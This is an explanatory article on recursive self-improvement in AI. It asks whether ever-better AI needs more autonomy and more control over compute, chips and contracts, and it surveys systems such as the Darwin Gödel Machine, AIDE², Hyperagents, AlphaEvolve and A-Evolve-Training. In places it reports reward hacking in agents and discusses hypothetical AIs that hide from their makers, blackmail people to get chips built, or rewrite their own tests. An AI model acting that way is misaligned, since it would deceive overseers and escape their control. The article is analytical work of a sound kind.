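# Does recursive self-improvement in AI require growing autonomy and access to the outside world?

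## What recursive self-improvement is and what it consumes

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) helps make a better AI, which then helps more in making the next one. Each AI may be a separate program with its own code and training, so the process does not require a single program that edits itself. For decades, recursive self-improvement was a theoretical subject. Several of the companies that build the most capable models now report on their progress toward it, though they do not all use the term in the same way.

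### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (sometimes cited as Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959, before he had a name for it.

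Half a century later, Yampolskiy (2015) quoted the passage near the start of *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* but left out its final clause. Vernor Vinge included that clause when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. So Good thought the explosion might happen without a loss of control.

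Good's argument also covers only design. He infers that greater intelligence would produce better designs, but he does not address how those designs would become working machines. Someone or something still has to build them, with materials and equipment that a design does not supply.

Even within design, the explosion needs a further premise. In *Self-Improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall asked readers to suppose that human intelligence is enough, given time, to create an artificial intellect equal to a human one, which could then create another at the same level. It does not follow that either the human or the AI could keep improving without limit. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If this holds,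 a system AI₀ that can produce a slightly more capable AI₁ starts a series that, by mathematical induction, reaches superintelligence at some AIₙ. Without it, the gains may shrink with each step until progress stalls.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the idea more specific by describing a program that works on itself. In *Re: seed AI*, an email to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contrasts such a program with human culture, where knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge but the brains that acquire it stay roughly the same. He called this weak self-improvement, because a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. A seed AI would be capable of strong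 self-improvement, in which the changes feed back on the improver. If the program rewrote the routine it uses to find faults in code, its next search for faults would go better, and that search could cover the routine itself.

Yudkowsky expected an early seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by its programmers. The programmers would contribute most of the progress for a long time, though the process might later continue without them. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum he founded, makes this autonomy part of the definition rather than a possible later stage: a seed AI rewrites its own source code "without human intervention".

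Today's leading systems do not fit the idea of a self-rewriting program well. Most of what a large language model can do lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read and revise these line by line like source code. Developers usually improve such a model by changing the training programs or the data and then training again, often from scratch. Yampolskiy allowed for this in 2015 when he suggested that a recursively improving system might best be thought of as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

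### Why present definitions differ

Yampolskiy distinguished recursive self-improvement from ordinary self-improvement by requiring that the system get better at improving itself. A program that optimises other programs for speed does not meet this requirement when someone applies it to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds the gain is zero. Buying more memory does not meet the requirement either, because the system becomes faster but no better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would meet it. He also distinguished a direct version, in which the system makes every modification itself, from an indirect one, which includes teams of people and AI. He hesitated to call what the teams of his own day did "self-improvement", because the scientists in them had not been enhanced.

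Current definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work AI must do. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, found that some AI companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The programmer Willison (2026) similarly defines the term on his weblog as "when AI systems help train their successors".

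*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term in the stricter sense of an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable, even though Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase by May 2026. It distinguishes "full" recursive self-improvement from a future in which AI does most of the development but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A researcher named Yang made a similar distinction in Der Spiegel (2026). He argued that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into tasks by itself, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's systems should improve. Scientific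 American described Anthropic's sense more loosely, as systems that design and build their successors "with little human input", which allows some human involvement.

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the term for different purposes. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) is a note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its two writers, economists who worked on models of how AI may speed up AI research, say they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to forecast capabilities, and above all to learn whether progress will accelerate. For such a forecast, a loop in which an engineer approves every change matters as much as an equally fast loop without one. But someone who worries about losing control of AI has reason to care a great deal about whether an engineer still approves each change.

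The definition of recursive self-improvement also determines which questions make sense. If it means improvement without people, the definition already includes autonomy, which leaves nothing to investigate. If any contribution counts, the term covers almost all modern software, since programmers have long used programs to write better programs. The definition at the start of this section falls between these two. It requires that AI contribute to a better AI and that the better AI contribute more to the next, but it leaves open how much people do.

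Even Anthropic's strict sense of recursive self-improvement does not require an AI to obtain its own computing power. Anthropic introduces it with the condition "given enough compute", and expects the pace of full recursive self-improvement to depend on how much computing power is available, or on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. An AI could therefore design and develop its successor with no human help while people owned every machine it ran on.

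### The inputs of one improvement step

When a company builds a model better than its current one, that single step uses eight kinds of input, whether people or AI systems do the work.

- Ideas are proposals about what to change, for instance the mix of training data or the way the model receives feedback, together with a judgement about which proposal to try first.
- Write access to code or weights lets a researcher or an AI system put a change into effect, by editing the programs that train and run the model or by adjusting the weights through further training.
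- Compute, short for computing power, runs the small trial experiments, the large training run that produces the new model, and any AI researchers that take part.
- Data, such as text, program code and records of attempts at tasks, gives the training process the examples from which it sets the weights.
- An evaluator, which may be an automatic test, another model or a human judge, decides whether a change counts as an improvement and so which of many variants to keep.
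- Hardware means the chips, memory, networks and power supply from which compute comes.
- Money pays for the hardware or its rental, for electricity and data, and for the people who do whatever the AI does not.
- Permission to deploy is the decision, by a company or a government, that the new model may start work.

Compute and hardware are separate inputs. A building full of chips delivers compute for years, so a chain of improvements can use a great deal of compute without anyone making a new chip. The improvements would then come only from better algorithms, code and training, which is called a software-only loop. Money can sometimes substitute for some of the other inputs. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that an AI project with an important result to show might attract funding and buy a much larger cluster of computers. In that example, the AI produces the result and people buy the computers.

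A self-improvement loop also needs permission, which governments sometimes withhold. In 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. But the loop only needs permission to use the new model to develop the next one, so a model that no customer may use could still do research inside the company that made it.

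An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how AI can supply some of these inputs while people supply others. The company gave agents, programs that use Claude to carry out tasks over many steps, an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, so the ideas within the project were theirs. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so they supplied the evaluator. The experiment was not a complete step of recursive self-improvement,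 because it produced no successor to Claude and its result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Autonomy, access and agency

People who ask how much freedom recursive self-improvement needs often treat autonomy and access as one property. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out its work without human direction or approval. Access is the set of means and channels a system can use, whoever granted them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw much the same distinction and point out that identical models can differ in access, since one copy may run in an isolated test environment while another talks to users and operates software tools.

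An AI agent can have a great deal of autonomy with almost no access to the outside world. For example, its owners might leave it alone for a month on a computer with no network connection, with training code, data and tests, and instructions to make the code run faster. Nobody approves its edits. An assistant with a web browser and a company payment card has wide access, but it has little autonomy if a supervisor must confirm each message and purchase before it goes through.

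Agency here means acting on the world in pursuit of goals. For example, an agent asked to cut a laboratory's computing bill might write to several providers, compare their offers, negotiate with one of them and sign a contract. Acting on matters so far outside the machine takes both autonomy and access. The ability to adapt is not enough, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a model can adapt its responses to new information without having the permission or the interface to act on anything.

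The boundaries are not absolute. A system that can only produce text still has influence if people rely on what it writes, and the agent in the sealed computer will affect the outside world once its owners adopt its code. But the owners can choose not to adopt it.

In practice, companies grant autonomy and access in different combinations. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested settings one by one, and in about two hours it found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. It chose its own tests, but ran them on machines the engineer had given it access to for this task.

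For every input on the list, the first question is whether a self-improvement loop needs it, meaning that improvement slows or stops when the supply does. If so, the second question is whether the AI itself must control the supply or whether people can provide it. A university physics department needs electricity, for example, but it does not need to own a power station. An AI that improves its successors might likewise be able to rely on others for compute, data or money, or it might have to secure some of them for itself. What an AI might try to obtain beyond its needs is a separate question about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to want the same resources.

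## The argument that each improvement needs more control over the world

One answer is that people can supply these inputs only for a while, and an AI that keeps improving must eventually secure them for itself. On this view, it starts by improving its own code but soon runs out of gains there. It then needs more compute, then better chips, then factories and the suppliers and contracts they depend on. Nobody seems to have published this argument step by step, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction from pieces that different writers put forward separately.

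1. Designing a better system is not the same as building it.
2. Each kind of improvement runs out. Changes to code, for instance, bring smaller and smaller gains until further changes are hardly worth making.
3. The next kind of improvement needs a further means, something that the previous kind did not consume, such as a new type of chip.
4. If the AI relies on others for this means, the chain of improvements stalls.
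5. Therefore the AI must gain control of the build process, which is everything that turns a design into a working successor. It must also be able to contract, that is, to obtain goods and work from people or firms by agreement and payment.

The first four statements are premises, and the fifth is the conclusion, which follows only if the chain of improvements continues. A reader who accepts the premises but doubts that an AI could ever control factories and suppliers should conclude instead that self-improvement will stall. Most of the writers who contributed pieces of the argument are sceptics who reached a similar conclusion.

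### Where the premises come from

Much of the argument appears in an exchange on LessWrong from the early 2010s, in which members answered template questions about the risks of AI. One participant expected a program to improve itself explosively, which the forum calls "FOOM", and to start altering its own hardware along the way. A sceptic answered that engineers design processors so that no sequence of instructions can alter them irreversibly, so any feedback through hardware has to leave the chip and usually pass through people, who are slow and make mistakes. Another member asked what would happen if the program designed a new machine, with an automated chip plant attached, and used money or blackmail to get people to build it. The sceptical reply was that this would still depend on people, and that years would pass between improvements while the rest of the world improved too. Somebody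 would have to build the self-improving system as well as design it, and the factory would have to make much more than chips.

Someone on the other side granted that the program would eventually have to build hardware, but argued that the early rounds would probably be software improvements and that hardware could wait until the program was clever enough to find such work simple. The sceptics replied that a program eventually gets all it can out of a given machine, and that it would probably become unable to find further improvements even sooner. These comments contain the first three premises and a milder form of the fourth, in which reliance on people slows the chain of improvements without stopping it.

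*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a post that questions whether donors should fund work on AI risk, comes closest to a list of premises. One of its conditions for an intelligence explosion is that the AI can create or acquire resources, technologies or the support of a civilisation. Mobile phones already depend on chip factories that cost billions, so an AI would have to rely on a technological civilisation or else control advanced assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things at the molecular scale. The post allows either option, whereas premise 4 rules out relying on a civilisation. It also doubts that money would solve the problem, because companies take time and experience to run and an AI could not create a new Intel within a few years without its creators noticing.

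Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, raised a newer objection of the same kind in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* in October 2026. He said that recursive self-improvement is impossible for a system that cannot also enhance its own training and hardware and "test it exhaustively in real world settings". Requiring real-world tests widens the argument, since a successor might pass every test on a computer and still fail in a hospital or a factory. But the objection does not explain why the AI has to do all this itself. If a company improved the hardware and ran the tests for it, the cycle of improvement could continue.

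Premise 3 assumes that an AI exhausts one kind of improvement before moving on to the next. Another LessWrong commenter proposed a ranking that could serve as the order, sorting self-improving systems by the layer they can reach: source code, byte code (an intermediate form between source code and the processor's own instructions), machine code, logic gates, production processes and finally physics. The commenter treated the complexity of the optimisation a system can carry out as a separate matter. The ranking gives no reason to think that an AI must work its way through the layers.

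Ranking by layer measures access, while the five-level framework that prompted the Live Science article measures something closer to autonomy. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarises that framework, by Duan and colleagues, as ordering recursive self-improvement from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. An AI could reach the top of that scale while changing only source code. Conversely, a controller that adjusts the machines in a chip factory by fixed rules reaches the layer of production processes with hardly any autonomy.

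### One chain, from agent program to chip factory

A hypothetical company owns a coding agent and gives successive versions of it five tasks, each further from the agent's own code. What is the least access the agent would need for each task, and who could supply whatever else the task requires?

The agent's first task is to improve its own agent program, the software around the model that sets its instructions, memory and tools. The agent needs write access to a copy of this software, a computer that can run the model, and tests to show whether the new version works better. The company can supply all of this on machines with no outside connection. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that edits such software, and its changes take effect at once without further training. Human experts can take over roles from the models in that system, including the role of scheduler. Premise 1 has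 little force at this step, because completing the design of a program also produces the program.

The second task is to make the training code faster. Schlak (2026) reports in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that AI has already done this on a small scale, improving snippets of code that govern how quickly a model trains in tests. The agent needs a copy of the code and a few chips to time short runs. An engineer can read the new lines and install them, so the agent does not need permission to change the company's working version.

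Next the company wants a retrained model. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so at this step building the model costs far more than designing it. Even so, the agent only has to submit a recipe, such as a mix of data and a training method, and read the results. Staff can choose the data and the tests, and start the run on chips that the company owns or rents. Live Science describes an experiment that came close to this step, in which a system called A-Evolve-Training had to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds it tried different training techniques, adjusted later experiments based on the results, and modestly raised the model's benchmark scores.

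For the fourth task, designing a new chip, the agent needs design software, a specification and a way to test the circuit. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents took 80 hours to build an accelerator, a circuit that speeds up part of running a language model. The agents fitted it to a field-programmable gate array, a ready-made chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, so the design could run without anyone manufacturing a new chip.

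Manufacturing a competitive chip takes much more. By the same paper's estimate, just getting a new chip to the manufacturing stage normally costs over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer from RTL to Silicon*, one set of masks, the stencils for printing an advanced chip, costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first version rarely goes into production. Someone has to pay, send off the design and measure the samples that come back, but a person can do this for the AI. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one developer directed a group of AI agents and submitted a chip design to a shared community production run within five weeks of starting.

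A new chip factory is the improvement furthest removed from the agent's own code. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that a leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. If someone sent the agent specifications and production data, it could draft plans and later suggest adjustments to the machines. A chip maker would still raise the money, obtain the permits, buy the equipment and hire the builders.

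Over these five steps, the agent's minimum access hardly grows. It needs to edit a copy of its own program at the start, and after that it needs a way to submit designs and receive results. The work that others must do grows, and so does the number of people who could delay or refuse it. If the chain does push an AI towards control, it does so by making the AI depend more on these people.

### Needing a means and controlling it

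Premises 1 to 3 show at most that somebody must supply further means. Only premise 4, that relying on others stalls the chain of improvements, supports the claim that the AI must control those means itself. Sienicki and Sienicki also allow that autonomous recursive self-improvement may still depend on human infrastructure and resources.

Some means of improvement may even work better when the AI does not control them. The explainer *Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that current systems work best with a fixed external evaluator that they do not control. A system that could rewrite its own test might raise its score without improving.

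Premise 4 is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because an AI that contracts with a chip maker still relies on that chip maker. If all reliance on others stalled the chain, contracts would not help, and the AI would have to own every mine, factory and power station itself. So the premise must mean only that the chain stalls when the AI relies on other people's decisions about what to buy and build. But the company that owns the AI can sign the same contract, and the chips will take just as long to make. An AI that signs for itself gains only where the company would have refused or taken too long to decide.

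In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* (2018), Turchin considers one such case, an AI hiding from its makers. To get specialised chips, it would need money, access to chip factories and people's help. It cannot ask its makers for these, and a large order for chips might expose it. Yet Turchin also suggests that an AI aligned with its organisation may outperform one that has rebelled, because the rebel must use resources to escape and hide. If so, an AI would improve faster by relying on others.

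The argument also depends on what counts as part of the AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. Turchin suggests that it could be an organisation, including its people, such as Google. Such an organisation already buys chips and signs contracts, so it meets the conclusion's requirement for contracting without any AI having gained control of anything.

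### Four readings of "requires"

The claim that self-improvement requires control over the world is also ambiguous. It could mean that control is necessary for any improvement at all, for repeated improvement, for unlimited improvement, or for improving faster than rivals. Each version depends on a different premise.

If the claim is that any improvement at all requires more control over the world, it depends on premise 1, since the first gain comes before anything has run out. The claim then fails, because an agent that rewrites its own program has already built what it designed. The small gains in A-Evolve-Training also came from training techniques, not from a new chip.

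If the claim is instead about repeated improvement over years, Premise 2 matters most, because the AI needs further means only once the easier kinds of improvement have run out. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, concludes that the barriers to improvement through algorithms alone are too high for an intelligence explosion. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that software advances alone could drive one.

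There is some evidence of a limit for the agent program, the first step in the chain. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatically rewriting agent programs did not consistently do better than using more computation on each task, given equal budgets. But an AI that gets no further with its agent program can turn to training code, so the result is little evidence of a limit for software as a whole. Growth models study whether software improvement runs out on a fixed stock of chips. Even if it does, premise 2 shows only that the chain needs new hardware, which people could keep supplying.

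Unlimited improvement is a much stronger requirement, and it makes premise 2 almost certain. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers, from an outward one, which turns increasing amounts of matter into computers. The inward explosion ends when the matter has become computronium, the most efficient computer possible, and the outward one ends when all accessible matter has been used. Improvement therefore can't be strictly unlimited, but reaching the physical limits would still take vast amounts of matter. The argument then depends mainly on premise 3. Premise 4 also becomes easier to believe, since people would have strong reasons to stop supplying matter long before it ran out.

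The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines something like the outward explosion. He told Schlak that robots that can operate machines and tools could build more robots like themselves, and he expects the true leap in intelligence to begin when AI can navigate the real world as well as a human. Still, a system might far surpass human abilities without coming near either of Hutter's limits, so a requirement that applies only at those limits may never apply to the systems people worry about.

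Premise 4 is decisive under competition. If an AI has to improve faster than its rivals, relying on others can make it lose by slowing it down, even if nobody refuses its requests. The sceptic on LessWrong had this in mind when objecting that the world would catch up between improvements. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats the decision to start self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Whoever starts the process, such as a company, makes that choice, so a race could lead a company to give its AI more freedom before the AI sought any.

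How much time an AI would save by not waiting for human decisions depends on the step. If an experiment on an agent program takes ten minutes and an engineer's approval takes an hour, removing the approval lets seven rounds fit into the time of one. If a new chip takes two years, a week spent on approval adds only about 1%, and an AI that ran the factory itself would save much more than that week only if it also built faster than people do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that developers can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in software, where an AI needs the least access to the outside world, and weakest in chip making, where it would need the most.

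## Self-improving programs that run in closed environments

A program can improve itself if it has a computer to run on and some way to judge whether a change helped. The oldest detailed design of this kind uses mathematical proof to evaluate changes, while the systems researchers have built use tests. Most of these systems edit only the harness, the agent program around a language model, and leave the model unchanged.

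### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes it as a problem solver that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a proof searcher and some program for solving its problems, possibly a poor one. *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's short history of AI, lists the axioms the searcher uses. They describe the hardware, the initial software and whatever is known about the environment, and they include a utility function that defines what the machine should maximise, such as its total future reward. The searcher systematically generates pairs of a program and a proof. The machine runs the program if the proof shows that doing so would rewrite the software in a way that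 increases utility. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

It isn't enough to prove that the new code beats the old. The machine could also keep its present code for now and look for a better rewrite, so it has to prove that

utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing the search.

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber concludes that every such rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and utility function. The machine cannot get stuck on a version that is only better than similar versions, because it has already proved that searching for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. He adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. This claim covers only rewrites with proofs, however, and engineers often improve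 software without proving that their changes will help.

No one has built a full Gödel machine, because the proofs it needs are out of reach for any realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool looks useful, but its effect depends on the task and on how the language model was trained, and in some setups it may confuse the agent. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that describe how a model with billions of weights will respond to it, and nobody knows how to write them. The proof searcher's efficiency guarantee is also only asymptotic, so it sets no practical limit on how long the first proof might take.

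Even a working Gödel machine would have limits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that proving that a rewrite is useful is different from proving that the agent can now solve a kind of problem that was previously beyond its resources.

### From proofs to tests

Most working systems replace the proof with a loop of proposing a change, running the changed program, scoring it, and keeping or discarding it. *Dalek* describes STOP, an early example from 2024, as a minimal form of this loop. In STOP, an "improver" program uses a language model to raise other programs' scores, and is then given its own code to improve. The language model itself doesn't change. Average performance rose over successive iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

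The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applied the cycle to a complete coding agent. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration had four steps.

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analysed the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code, which produced a new agent.
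3. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it went on to 50 more, and the most promising agents on one benchmark faced a larger set.
4. The system archived every agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and discarded the rest.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed frozen, so the gains came from the harness. For example, the agent became able to edit specific strings instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The harness also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used. With that model, the original agent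 solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

Later systems changed how the search picks parents and edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine was built to address a mismatch between these two abilities. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, and a theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system estimates this value from the descendants it has already tested. *Mendel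 Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, and describes a system that bases edits on comparisons across several tasks. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, edits its own tools while working on a problem.

### AIDE² and Hyperagents

Two systems from 2026 provide the strongest evidence on harness improvement. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the first, AIDE², at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In its inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a measure of success and a fixed sum of money, and tries to improve the code before the money runs out. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version only if it scores better on data that the research agent never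 sees. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a higher score means the new version uses the money better.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version divided its effort among several strategies, whereas the first had always refined the best candidate so far. It also read short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including one in weather forecasting, a field the selection tasks did not cover. Two other runs also produced improvements, though they kept only two and four rewrites.

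The agents had some influence over their evaluator. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. On separate tasks, they found that the rate of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the intended result, fell from 55% to 32%.

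In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people told each agent what to improve. The second system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), puts this procedure into the same editable program as the agent that does the tasks. Over 100 iterations, the system's accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71. Its score for designing reward functions, the formulas used to train simulated robots, rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The initial agent scored zero on the prediction task only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the first gain looks larger than it was.

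The new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, but its editable procedure helped in other fields. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on paper review until the researchers adapted its procedure by hand, which raised its score to 0.59. The new system did this adaptation itself, so its advantage was needing less human engineering.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs other than itself. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores the modified programs, then adds the best correct ones to a database that it draws on for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection,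 with the evaluator as the measure of fitness.

The process becomes a self-improvement loop when Google applies it to the computing behind its own models. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, and one of the programs AlphaEvolve improved helps train Gemini. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve made an important kernel (a low-level routine) in Gemini's architecture 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms* also reports that AlphaEvolve sped up another routine, FlashAttention, by as much as 32.5%, and that some optimisations that took people weeks now take days.

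Google DeepMind (2025) said it had deployed such algorithms in its data centres, hardware and software over the previous year. Google DeepMind (2026) credited AlphaEvolve with a 20% cut in the excess data that its Spanner database writes to storage, and with helping to design its next generation of AI chips.

These are improvements to systems in real use, unlike the results of most of the other experiments. But the feedback to Gemini is weak. If a training run takes 100 days, a 1% reduction produces the same model one day sooner. That saving improves AlphaEvolve only if the company uses the time or computing power to train a better model.

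Google has since made a larger claim. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, credited advances in recursive self-improvement for Gemini's faster development and better performance. He also said human oversight would remain essential. The report does not quantify AI's contribution, so it does not show whether the feedback has become stronger than in AlphaEvolve's published results.

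### A-Evolve-Training

Unlike the harness systems, A-Evolve-Training changes a model's weights, the parameters adjusted during training. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used it for post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its initial large body of data. They applied it to a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion parameters and tested it in a public competition on logical puzzles.

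In each of four rounds, eight AI agents began with the same copy of the training code, data pipeline and model. One served as a baseline, and each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data or a new training schedule. The agents started the training runs, fixed failures and scored the results. Another agent collected the evidence, and a "meta agent" used it to write instructions for the next round, following rules it could not edit. An earlier version had specialised agents that built on one another's intermediate results, as a human team might, but it failed because too many uncontrolled differences accumulated.

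The system's score on the competition leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and finally 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. In the third round, the agents raised their own internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The meta agent then revised its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose again.

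Shi and colleagues call this discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had already decided which test to trust. The system's fixed rules told the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores, and the system then detected when its internal test became misleading. The leaderboard also guided the search, so the final score may partly reflect selection for that test. The researchers ran the campaign only once.

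Each of the four rounds started from the original model, and the newly trained models did not take over the research. Only the instructions and a record of findings passed from one round to the next. The experiment therefore shows that AI can carry out the training part of an improvement step on its own, but not that the resulting model would do the next step better.

### What each system could reach

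The table compares what these systems could change with what they could not. The scores come from different tests, so they are not comparable between rows.

| System | Could change | Stayed fixed | Network access | Rounds and compute | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | Language models, tests, rule for choosing parents | Limited, with calls to model providers | 80 iterations, about two weeks for SWE-bench, with a time limit on each execution | SWE-bench sample 20% to 50%; Polyglot 14.2% to 30.7% |
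| Hyperagents | Its agent code and the procedure for improving it | Language models, tests, and the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments | No general external access | 100 iterations, or 80 for coding, with limits on time, memory and compute | Paper review 0 to 0.710; robot rewards 0.060 to 0.372; Polyglot 8.4% to 26.7% |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Language models, outer agent, selection rule | Calls to language models; the main text specifies no other access | 99 proposals in eight days, with a fixed budget per task | Selection score 0.703 to 0.778 |
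| AlphaEvolve | Programs supplied by users | Task, evaluator, and Gemini models during a search | The search needs language models, evaluators and a program database | Repeated rounds, often over a few days | Gemini kernel 23% faster; training time down 1% |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training code, data, model weights, search instructions | Starting model, evaluation code, basic rules | Computing clusters and a public leaderboard | Four rounds of eight agents over several weeks | Leaderboard score 0.80 to 0.86 |

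*Hyperagents* gives the clearest evidence that self-improvement needs little access, because it combines large gains with the tightest documented limits. The agents worked inside containers, which are isolated software environments, with no general connection to the internet. They needed a language model, which the researchers supplied, and running a model on a local machine could remove even that connection. A-Evolve-Training needed more: large computing clusters and scores from an outside leaderboard. However, its owners could supply the clusters and replace the leaderboard with a private test. The recorded gains did not require any of these systems to earn money, buy hardware or persuade anyone to help.

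### Whether the gains compound

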